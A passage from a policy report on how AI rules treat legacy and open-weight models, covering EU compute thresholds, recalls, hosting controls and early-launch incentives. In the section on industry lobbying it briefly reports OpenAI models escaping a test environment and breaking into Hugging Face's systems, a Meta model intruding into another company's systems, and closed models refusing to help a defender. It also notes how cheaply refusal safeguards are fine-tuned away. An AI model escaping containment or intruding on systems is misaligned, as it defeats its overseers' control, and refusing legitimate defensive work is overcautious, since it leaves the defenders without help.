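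Outsiders who use reinforcement learning may be unsure which compute to count. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes "directly" to updating the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates many attempts at each task, which can take more compute than the updates that follow. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Plover this way, including 2.2 × 10²⁴ to generate attempts. If generating attempts isn't a direct contribution, only 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts, which is below the threshold. When assessing systemic risk, however, the Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data the developer throws away, so the same run could have a much higher total.

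Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, fits the threshold even less well. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on about 800,000 examples it had produced with its R1 model. One of them, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, solved 70% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition exam, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the fine-tuning took roughly a two-thousandth of the compute needed to train a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier who did the same to a legacy model today would fall far below the one-third threshold, even though the change in capability would be hard to call insignificant.

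Under the guidelines' annex, the cumulative compute count for a distilled model need not include the training of its teacher, the original model. DLA Piper told readers that this compute must be included, which would make many more distilled models count as large. The firm's point holds better for quantised models, because they reuse the original weights, stored less precisely.

It is also unclear whether an original developer can distil a legacy model into a small one and keep the delay. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries unclear, which suggests that the distilled model is part of the legacy model's lifecycle. But if the distilled model had a large pre-training run of its own, it should count as new.

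Merging creates the reverse problem. Anyone with a decent computer can average the weights of two compatible models in minutes, using hardly any compute, yet the Commission includes the compute used to train both models in the cumulative total for systemic risk. If a hobbyist merged Plover with another model that had taken 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, and on a literal reading the merged model would have systemic risk. People often merge two fine-tuned versions of the same base, and the guidelines don't specify whether the base's compute counts twice. Nobody is likely to enforce the rule this way, but the example shows that a compute count can greatly overstate the change it is supposed to represent.

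### GPT-5 and other disputed releases

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If GPT-5 was a new model, OpenAI had to publish a training-data summary on the day of release. If it came from the same large pre-training run as a model OpenAI had already released in Europe, OpenAI has until August 2027 to publish the summary.

*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from the European digital-policy group Open Future, treats GPT-5 as a new model and criticizes OpenAI for publishing one sentence about the model's training data instead of the official template. Uuk had already reported concerns about GPT-5's compliance that September in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. In the months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was still assessing whether newer models fell under the immediate obligations, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short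 of EU transparency rules on training data*.

OpenAI may have held back its training data summaries because it couldn't yet be fined, rather than because it disagreed about the word "new". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, even for models plainly released after the cut-off. They presumed that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission couldn't fine anyone. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 supports their explanation, as it is dated 30 July 2026, nearly eight months after OpenAI put the model on the EU market and three days before enforcement began.

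These later summaries show how OpenAI applies the lifecycle rule. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, and that the disclosures also apply to later releases in its lifecycle. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) use the same wording, so by its own account OpenAI has started at least three new lifecycles since December 2025. The GPT-5.2 summary also names GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family as sources of synthetic training data. OpenAI evidently considers that a new model can be trained on legacy models' output without becoming a derivative of them, and the Commission's treatment of distillation gives this view some support.

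The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been collecting the summaries. On its page *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab reports finding 80 and counts 46 models that it thinks lack a required summary. GPT-5 is on none of the lab's lists, and the lab gives no reason.

The list of missing summaries includes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, which had been available since May. If Anthropic built both on the same pre-training run, Opus 4.1 is a legacy model under the lifecycle rule and its summary isn't due until August 2027. The list may be based on release dates alone. It also includes OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, released the same day. If GPT-OSS is a new model, an open-source licence wouldn't exempt it from the summary.

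Another dispute concerns two models released long after the cut-off. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab noted that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab reasoned that if Luna is the base for Sol, one summary could cover both, unless they differ enough to count as separate models. Given their capabilities, it was inclined to treat them as separate.

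That test seems to apply to outsiders. When the same company makes both models, they count as one under the guidelines if they share a pre-training run, even if their capabilities differ greatly. The lab's approach would tell the public more, but the Commission doesn't use it. People outside OpenAI can't check whether Luna and Sol count as one model without knowing how the company trained them.

Companies also divide up their models in different ways. AI Accountability Lab found that Google had published one document for a whole family of models despite significant differences in how it trained them. Anthropic and Mistral had written separate summaries for models within a family, some with different release dates on the EU market. A developer that decides for itself what counts as one model also largely decides which of its models are legacy models. The AI Office can now demand training records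 to check, but in September Slaughter and May (2026) still considered many of the issues that matter most to model providers unclear.

### California's tests for a modified model

California's SB 53 requires developers to report on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. This duty covers the original developer's own updates, which the Commission never treats as new models. If a developer doubled the compute of a legacy model through reinforcement learning, it would get no extra time in California because of the model's age, provided that the change was substantial and the result was large enough to be a frontier model.

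SB 53's weakness is that it lets large developers set their own test, in their safety frameworks, for when an updated model counts as new. A company could write that only a rise in dangerous capabilities counts, or that a certain amount of additional compute does. It has an obvious reason to choose a test that its updates seldom meet. But the framework is public, so critics can compare the test with the company's releases. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they have no published test. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

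This approach can capture changes that a compute threshold misses. If a developer fine-tunes its model on a few thousand examples and finds that it has become much better at designing viruses, the change is substantial in any ordinary sense. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would have to address it in its continuing risk assessment, although for a legacy model this duty would apply only from August 2027.

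California's SB 53, on the other hand, is lenient towards outsiders who modify a model, because the only compute that counts towards its threshold is what the developer itself has used. Someone who downloads another company's frontier model and trains it with half as much compute again could be a provider in the EU and still have no duties under SB 53.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, explicitly addressed outsiders who fine-tune a model. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

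For a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would have been about 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one-third. The two thresholds diverge as models grow. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, SB 1047's would still have been 3 × 10²⁵, or 3% of the original, while the Commission's would be about 3.3 × 10²⁶. A fixed threshold covers serious modifications of very large models sooner, but it also covers routine fine-tuning once ordinary jobs use that much compute. To deal with this, the bill would have let a state agency adjust the figures from 2027.

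SB 1047 was also clearer about fine-tunes below the threshold. The original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care that derivatives of its model didn't cause or enable catastrophic harm, even if it had published the weights and could neither see nor change the copies. The Commission expects something similar from providers of systemic-risk models when a modification is foreseeable, but it doesn't hold them responsible for each derivative.

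## What rules can do about weights already released

After a model's weights are published, a rule can still require the developer to document the model, test its own copy and stop distributing it. But no rule can make the developer change or monitor the copies on other people's machines, so to affect those copies, a government has to regulate the people who store, sell or use them.

No one can recall an open-weight model once it is released, but the developer of a new model can at least do safety work before publishing it. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models accepts that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model. For a legacy model, only the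 documentation and warnings are still possible.

| Duty | What the developer can still do | Effect on copies other people hold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | All of it, if the records survive | None needed |
| Capability tests and risk assessment | Test its own copy | None, but users and hosts learn what they have |
| Incident reports | Report what it hears about | None |
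| Monitoring for misuse | Monitor its own hosted service | None |
| Age checks, customer vetting, regional blocks | Apply them to new downloads | None |
| Safety fixes | Publish a corrected version | Only if the holder installs it |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Nothing useful | None |

Safety fixes for released weights prevent less misuse than they appear to, because the people who install them are mostly people who wouldn't have misused the model. Someone who values an old model because it complies with requests the fixed version would refuse has good reason to keep the old files.

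Testing a model after its weights are released is still useful, even though it doesn't change the copies people already have. A hospital that runs an old model can use the results to decide whether to replace it, and a hosting site can use them to decide whether to keep offering it. This only works if the developer publishes the results, which the AI Act doesn't generally require.

### What a recall could achieve

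Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest power over general-purpose models already in use. The current text (European Commission, *Article 93*) lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The request is closer to an order than the word suggests, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

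The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. In the definitions that the European Commission publishes, withdrawing a system means trying to stop its further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions cover measures "aiming" at a result, so if a court applied them to models, a provider could comply with a recall that left thousands of copies running, as long as it had done what it could. "Deployers" excludes people who use AI privately, so a recall under this definition wouldn't cover a hobbyist's copy.

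A developer can recall a hosted model by switching it off. With open weights, it could do the following:

- delete its own download pages and shut down any hosted version
- ask hosting sites to remove copies that others have uploaded
- contact the companies it knows are using the model
- publish a warning and, if it has one, a safer replacement

A developer can't erase or disable copies of a model that others have already downloaded, and often it can't even withdraw permission to use them. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, is irrevocable, so as far as copyright goes, people who have a model released under it may keep using it and passing it on.

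A recall would also probably come too late to contain a popular model. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Copying them takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while a structured dialogue with the AI Office would presumably take weeks. A recall could still keep the model away from people who hadn't downloaded it yet, and responsible companies would know to stop using it.

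It is unclear whether the Commission could request a recall of a legacy model before August 2027. The other measures in Article 93 require a breach of the provider's duties or an evaluation that found a serious systemic risk. A recall only has to be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission could argue that the power already applies. The provider would answer that it should hardly have to recall a model for which it has no duties yet. If the model were causing serious harm, the Commission would probably request a recall anyway.

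### Hosting sites and cloud providers

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a government can ban a dangerous open-weight model even after copies have spread. People mostly get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or run them on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The US can regulate all of these companies. Some people would still get hold of a banned model, but MacCarthy thinks driving it underground would make it unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

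A host can probably remove exact copies of a released model by computing a digital fingerprint of each file and deleting every match. But fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the fingerprint, and the host then has to rely largely on what the uploader says the file is. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, by Özcan and colleagues' count, which is too many to inspect by hand. People can also share files directly, without a host.

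Cloud providers are a better point of control for the largest models. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory takes about twenty chips with 80 gigabytes each, which few people own, so most users must rent them. A cloud company can easily drop a banned model from its own catalogue, but stopping a customer who rents bare machines and loads the weights privately is harder, because the company would have to look at customers' files. A rule for cloud providers would also not stop people from running small models on their laptops.

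The AI Act gives hosting services no role in regulating models, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly fills this gap. It requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows about such content and leaves it up can become liable for it. If supplying a model broke the AI Act, someone could presumably report its files. Reporting would be a slow way to deal with thousands of derivative models, but it needs no new law and applies equally to old and new uploads.

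MacCarthy accepts that neither hosts nor cloud providers help much when they are abroad. He proposes international cooperation, above all with China, which already works with the United States against child pornography networks and scam centres. Governments agree about those crimes, but China's policy is to promote open-weight models, so it may be slow to agree that a particular Chinese model is too dangerous to host.

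### Companies that build on open weights

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined where the models came from, how companies acquired them and whether the United States offered good alternatives. The chairs are concerned with the models' origin rather than their age, but their investigation provides some of the best evidence on how hard it is to stop the use of a published model.

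The chairmen's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. Similarly, police forces, farmers and power companies were already using drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI by the time the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

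The news article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) exaggerated how long it would take to remove the AI models, reporting that it would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword applies that description to removing technology such as Huawei's. For AI models, it says that tracing derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing them "can take months of work".

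The delivery company DoorDash gave the committees a more precise estimate. Replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. This is one company's own estimate, and a company facing a possible ban has little reason to make replacement sound easy. Six months is still short compared with the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment.

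Finding the models may be the harder part. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised it. A company using Cursor before then could have promised in good faith that it used no Chinese AI.

The chairmen make twelve recommendations, including these:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models
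- a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process
- a ban on Chinese models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

The two bans would apply to what agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators run now, so they would cover a model released in 2024 as easily as one released in 2026. The bill of materials would help with any such rule, whatever its purpose. But bans based on country of origin are a crude safety measure, because an American open-weight model with the same capabilities and equally removable safeguards would stay in use.

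The Trump administration is considering a milder approach. Companies would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hope to discourage the practice without banning it, though it wasn't clear in November whether the idea was gaining support. Disclosure wouldn't affect a criminal with a downloaded copy, but it would affect companies that care what their customers think, such as Airbnb, whose assistant runs on a customised Chinese model and handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day.

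In the EU, Article 25(4) of the AI Act, as amended in July, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model. The agreement must set out the information and technical help the supplier will give. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools doesn't cover suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that built a high-risk system on open weights it downloaded in 2024 may therefore need an agreement with a developer that has never heard of it or no longer exists. If the developer doesn't answer, the company's safest course is to switch to a model whose supplier will respond.

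### Users and public buyers

Individual users are the hardest group to regulate, because no authority could check what runs on millions of home computers. Governments can punish people for what they do with a model, as they do with other tools, but this usually happens after somebody has been harmed.

Public buyers are the easiest group to regulate, because an agency can refuse products that contain a certain model by adding a term to its contracts. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes procurement bans as one of Washington's main ways of restricting Chinese open-weight models without a general ban. As of October 2026, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for copying American models.

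A procurement rule can also have effects beyond government. A supplier that has to remove a model from the product it sells to agencies may remove it for all customers to avoid maintaining two versions. The rule won't affect companies that never sell to the government, and a generous waiver process could undo much of its effect.

### An old image model under the EU's new prohibitions

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Existing systems get no extra time, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. But it isn't obvious how the prohibitions apply to a model published years ago.

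Suppose a company posted an image model called Siskin and the code to run it in 2023. Siskin can turn an ordinary photograph into a nude image, and its only safeguard is a filter that users can switch off by deleting a line of code.

The law prohibits providers from placing such a system on the market or putting it into service if it is intended for making this material. The same prohibition applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deleting one line is hardly a significant modification, so a company that first released Siskin today would very probably break the law.

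The company released Siskin in 2023, though, and placing on the market means the *first* making available. If it took the download page down before December 2026, it has almost certainly not broken the prohibition. If the page is still up, the company would say that Siskin was placed on the market only once, in 2023. A regulator could reply that EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, and that every new download is a new unit. The July amendment treats all units of a system as one, but only for the high-risk exemption.

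The regulator seems to have the better argument. On the company's reading, a "nudification" app that launched in November 2026 could keep accepting new customers forever. Lawmakers allowed no transition period, so they can't have wanted that. The company might also argue that Article 5 covers systems, while Siskin is only a model. That argument would be more convincing if the company had posted the weights without the code.

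Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation mentions open-source releases directly. When people get around a system's safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, taking into account its "release and distribution strategy". Open-source developers are therefore subject to the prohibition but may have to do less after release. Two of the safeguards the recital lists, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, affect the weights, so every copy includes them, though fine-tuning may undo them. The recital also lists filters that run alongside the model, usage restrictions and abuse detection, which work only where somebody keeps them switched on.

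For Siskin, reasonable correction might mean replacing the download with a version trained on cleaned data and asking hosts to remove the old one, but copies from 2023 would still work. Article 93 might not apply if Siskin took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, because it would then fall below the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Authorities would have to use their powers over AI systems instead.

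The prohibition on use is much simpler, because the model's age doesn't matter. A business that uses Siskin to make this material in January 2027 breaks Article 5, even if the model's release in 2023 was lawful. A design studio doesn't break it by using Siskin for landscapes, even though Siskin lacks proper safeguards, or by accidentally producing a prohibited image.

Private users aren't deployers, so someone who makes such images at home is subject to national criminal law rather than this part of the Act. The Act may also not cover hobbyists who share fine-tuned versions of Siskin for free, since placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity. The prohibitions will probably be most effective against commercial apps and websites. Anyone who builds Siskin into a new app after 2 December 2026 is placing a new system on the market and can't rely on the model's age. Restricting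 these apps could still prevent a lot of abuse, because many of their potential users wouldn't know how to run the model themselves.

### Rules that leave out published weights

Some governments exempt models from a rule because their weights are public, so a model published next year could get the same exemption as one from 2023. Grandfathering, by contrast, depends on a cut-off date.

The US export rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but explicitly exempted any model whose weights were public. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, because anyone could download the better model instead. Each better open release would have freed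 more closed models from control. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May 2025 and told officials not to enforce it.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026, which cover 23 AI technologies, similarly exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft is a little closer to grandfathering than the American rule, because a model that is already public would not need a licence and a future one might.

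Another example is the US government's voluntary review of advanced models before release. The White House completed it in August 2026 but hasn't published the text. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the review examines models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and covers only "state-of-the-art" closed models. The White House hasn't explained why it left out open weights. Tech Brew suggests that a review would achieve little when anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards, and that the government wants American companies to publish more models to compete with China's.

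Industry had lobbied for lenient treatment. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang shared a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It started with 25 signatories and had 77 within days, including Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the signatories argue that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give defenders the same tools as attackers. Many signatories have a financial interest in lenient treatment. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run open models.

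Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain an attack that same month, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. The leading closed models couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and refused to process the evidence. A successful recall would have taken the open-weight model away from Hugging Face but left it with any attacker who ignored the recall.

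MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open weights but thinks open models should face the same safety review as closed ones. He points out that much of the risk comes from ordinary use. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it would make no sense to test 1.2 less strictly because its weights will be public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in his reply to the industry letter, calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asking for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

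MacCarthy's argument about removable safeguards is weaker. He says that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, so this is no reason to exempt open ones. But the developer of a closed model can notice a suspicious customer and close the account, which isn't possible when people run open weights themselves. Safeguards on open models can also be removed cheaply. The House report cites an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

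The low cost of removing safeguards is a good reason to test open models with the safeguards removed. It doesn't justify skipping the review, since a government would want to know whether a model is dangerous without safeguards before anyone publishes it. An exemption from pre-release review makes no difference for weights that are already public, but it means that the open models of 2026 will be released without a government review, and nobody will be able to recall those either.

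### How much stays outside the rules

Nobody can count the copies of a published model. Hosting sites count downloads, which are a poor substitute. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated testing system may fetch the same files every night.

Available figures suggest that people move to newer models fairly quickly but not completely. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The other five were older or less advanced, and some of the ten were about 400 times larger than others. These figures cover one list at one point in time and are now well over a year old.

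The base models used for derivatives also change as new models become popular. According to researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base model. Bot Mutiny notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository in the year before the House report. Neither figure shows how many people still use derivatives of older models such as Meta's early Llama releases.

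There is more evidence on how far open models trail the best closed ones, though each estimate measures something different.

| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group, cited by Özcan and colleagues | 2024 | Open and closed models on various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Written testimony to Congress by Mahmood | April 2026 | Chinese and American frontier capabilities | About 7 months |
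| Artificial Analysis, a testing company, cited by ComplexDiscovery | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best closed model on a general index | About 3 points (K3 scored 57) |
| An American developer, cited in the House report | September 2026 | Zhipu's newest model and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits | About 5 months |

The gap has probably narrowed since 2024, but the table doesn't prove it. Mahmood's figure is a general impression of two countries, and many of the American models it compares are closed while many of the Chinese ones are open. An index score can't be converted into months. The Zhipu result covers only one skill, though a worrying one, since the House report describes Mythos Preview as considered too dangerous for general release.

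A short gap makes older open models obsolete sooner. If a much better model is free to download, most people will stop using the one from 2023, and a rule that applies to new models will gradually cover most of what people use. Removing an old model also achieves little when anyone can download a better one. In a 2023 policy brief, researchers at Stanford and Princeton similarly asked governments to consider the *additional* danger of an open release compared with what is already available.

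An old model keeps its abilities when a better one appears. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. The same applies to old models, and whether a model's obsolescence reduces the risk depends on the type of harm.

Fixing software flaws gives some protection against cyberattacks that use models already released. A model that could break into most companies' systems in 2026 will be less dangerous in 2030 if those companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Attackers will probably have switched to newer models by then. Organisations that don't update their software will remain exposed to both old and new models.

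It helps much less with biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body. If an open-weight model can give a competent person real help in making a virus, that help will be about as useful in ten years as it is now, unless vaccines or controls on laboratory supplies improve.

Waiting for released models to become outdated hardly helps with abusive images. An image model from 2023 that can produce a convincing fake nude of a classmate will still be able to do so in 2040, and the harm to the person in the picture doesn't depend on whether better models exist.

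## Whether cut-off dates make developers release early

A cut-off date gives developers a reason to launch before it, because a legacy model comes with fewer duties or more time to meet them. Economists have found measurable responses to similar incentives among American truck buyers and forest owners. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether AI developers respond the same way, and no developer appears to have named a cut-off date as the reason for a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched major models in the week after the EU's cut-off of 2 August 2025, too late for those models to be treated as legacy models.

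### When an early launch pays

Launching early saves a developer money if the compliance costs it avoids are larger than what it loses by releasing a less finished or less tested model. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, is working on a model called Dunlin that will be ready on 1 August 2027. A new law applies from 1 June. Complying would cost $3 million up front for tests and documents, plus $2 million for each year Dunlin is on sale. Launching on 31 May, two months early, would cost $5 million in repairs, refunds and lost customers. These figures are made up, and the calculation ignores interest.

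| Rule | Saving from an early launch if Dunlin is on sale for 18 months | Saving if it is on sale for six years |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year compliance delay | $6 million, so launch early | $4 million, so wait |
| Permanent exemption | $6 million, so launch early | $15 million, so launch early |
| No exemption, but no fines for the first year | $0.3 million, so wait | $0.3 million, so wait |

Under the two-year delay, a model on sale for only 18 months never has to comply, so Larkfield saves the full $6 million. If Dunlin is on sale for six years, Larkfield still has to pay for the tests and documents in 2029 and saves only two years of running costs. A compliance delay can therefore be worth more for a short-lived model than for a long-lived one. This matters in the EU, where most hosted models from before the cut-off will be retired by the August 2027 deadline. A permanent exemption, by contrast,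 is worth most for products that stay in use for years.

In the last row, the law covers both old and new models, but the regulator can't fine anyone until June 2028. If Larkfield is willing to break the law until then, it can do so whether it launches in May or in August. Launching early only gives it two more months without running costs. Late enforcement therefore gives developers little reason to release early, though it does give them a reason to delay compliance.

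How far a company will bring a launch forward depends on how much it loses for each month it launches early. If Larkfield loses $2.5 million a month, it can justify launching about ten weeks early to save $6 million, or six months early to save $15 million. One would then expect launches to cluster just before the cut-off, with a gap just after it.

Larkfield's $5 million doesn't include harm to other people. If Larkfield releases Dunlin before its safety tests and the model helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. So Larkfield may release early even when the total harm is much greater than what the company saves.

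EU rules can make an early launch cheaper than in this example. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, Larkfield could launch a rough version before the cut-off and keep improving it without losing the extra time to comply. For high-risk systems, one sale before the cut-off is enough to qualify for grandfathering. Releasing a rough version to a few customers might cost far less than $5 million.

But the saving may be smaller, because a company that already complies for one model can reuse some of the work for the next. More than twenty companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed the EU's code of practice, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. They had therefore promised to do much of the work anyway, though some were late with their training-data summaries. A cut-off date also only affects launches that a company would otherwise have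 held back, since a company that would make more money by launching two months sooner would normally do so without any law.

### Trucks bought early and trees cut early

The closest parallel outside AI is a rush to buy trucks. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its pollution limits for new diesel trucks, but not for those already on the road. The agency expected the new equipment to add about $3,200 to the price of a truck, while industry analysts expected it to add $7,000 to $10,000. The trucks could cost well over $100,000.

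Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, used monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015 to estimate how many trucks people would have bought without the new limits, given the oil price, the state of the economy and the time of year. In the seven months before the limits began, which they date to July 2007, people bought 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than expected, in a market that averaged about 14,400. In the seven months afterwards, they bought roughly 4,700 to 5,200 fewer a month than expected. The increase and decrease roughly cancel out, which suggests that buyers moved their purchases forward and didn't buy more trucks overall.

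It is clearer that there was a rush than how large it was. Canada adopted the same limits at the same time and Mexico soon followed, which left no good comparison group. The oil price also rose by 66% during 2007. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's estimate ranged from about 2,200 to 7,400 extra trucks a month, depending on the length of the period they used. They found no effect as strong around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010, perhaps because those cost less and relied on familiar technology.

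Other studies of trucks don't entirely agree. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before the 2002 deadline. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no evidence that early buying affected factory employment around four sets of standards, including those of 2007. But a factory can meet a temporary rise in orders with overtime, so steady employment doesn't rule out a rush to buy.

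Forest owners have also acted before a rule applied to them. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land. If the species hasn't arrived yet, they can legally cut the trees it would need. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and providing habitat for a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

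Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, compared 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina at different distances from known woodpecker colonies between 1984 and 1990. They allowed for the age, type and value of the timber. The estimated chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand was 44.1% with no woodpeckers nearby and 50.9% with many. The result was weaker for colonies within five miles, possibly because the law already prevented some nearby owners from cutting. On average, owners in areas with many woodpeckers cut their trees up to 3.3 years younger. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes while most made none.

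A follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004), found little evidence of such cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the amount of old pine an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995 it also promised no further restrictions to owners who protected their existing woodpeckers. These changes may explain why early cutting faded, and they fit the idea that people act early when a rule would be expensive for them.

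AI resembles these cases in some ways. Developers knew the EU's cut-off date a year in advance, and publishing weights is at least as hard to reverse as cutting down a tree. As with the forest owners, a few companies might react strongly to the date while the rest ignore it.

But a truck buyer could get a finished vehicle before the deadline, and a 50-year-old pine already has a market value, while an AI model two months from completion may not be worth selling. The new equipment could also add nearly a tenth to the price of a truck, whereas the EU's duties for ordinary general-purpose models are mostly paperwork. Those duties could cost much more if a developer had to retrain a model, which is when the relief for legacy models that BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes is most valuable.

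It is also hard to know whether a rush does harm. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins point out that early purchases push some of the oldest, dirtiest trucks off the road, so they could raise or lower pollution overall. Similarly, a model launched early might replace an older one that has worse safeguards. This benefit is smaller if the older model has open weights, because people can keep running it.

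### Keeping an old product unchanged

If changing a product ends its exemption, the owner has a reason not to change it, even to make it safer. In AI law, this applies mainly to high-risk systems in the EU.

Suppose the maker of Shortlist, the hiring tool from an earlier example, finds in 2029 that retraining the tool would make it reject fewer qualified people. Retraining would cost $200,000 and prevent the loss of $700,000 worth of customers, so the company would normally do it. But if a regulator treats the retraining as a significant design change, the company must also spend $1.5 million to comply with the high-risk rules. The company would then lose less money by leaving the tool alone, regardless of the harm to rejected applicants.

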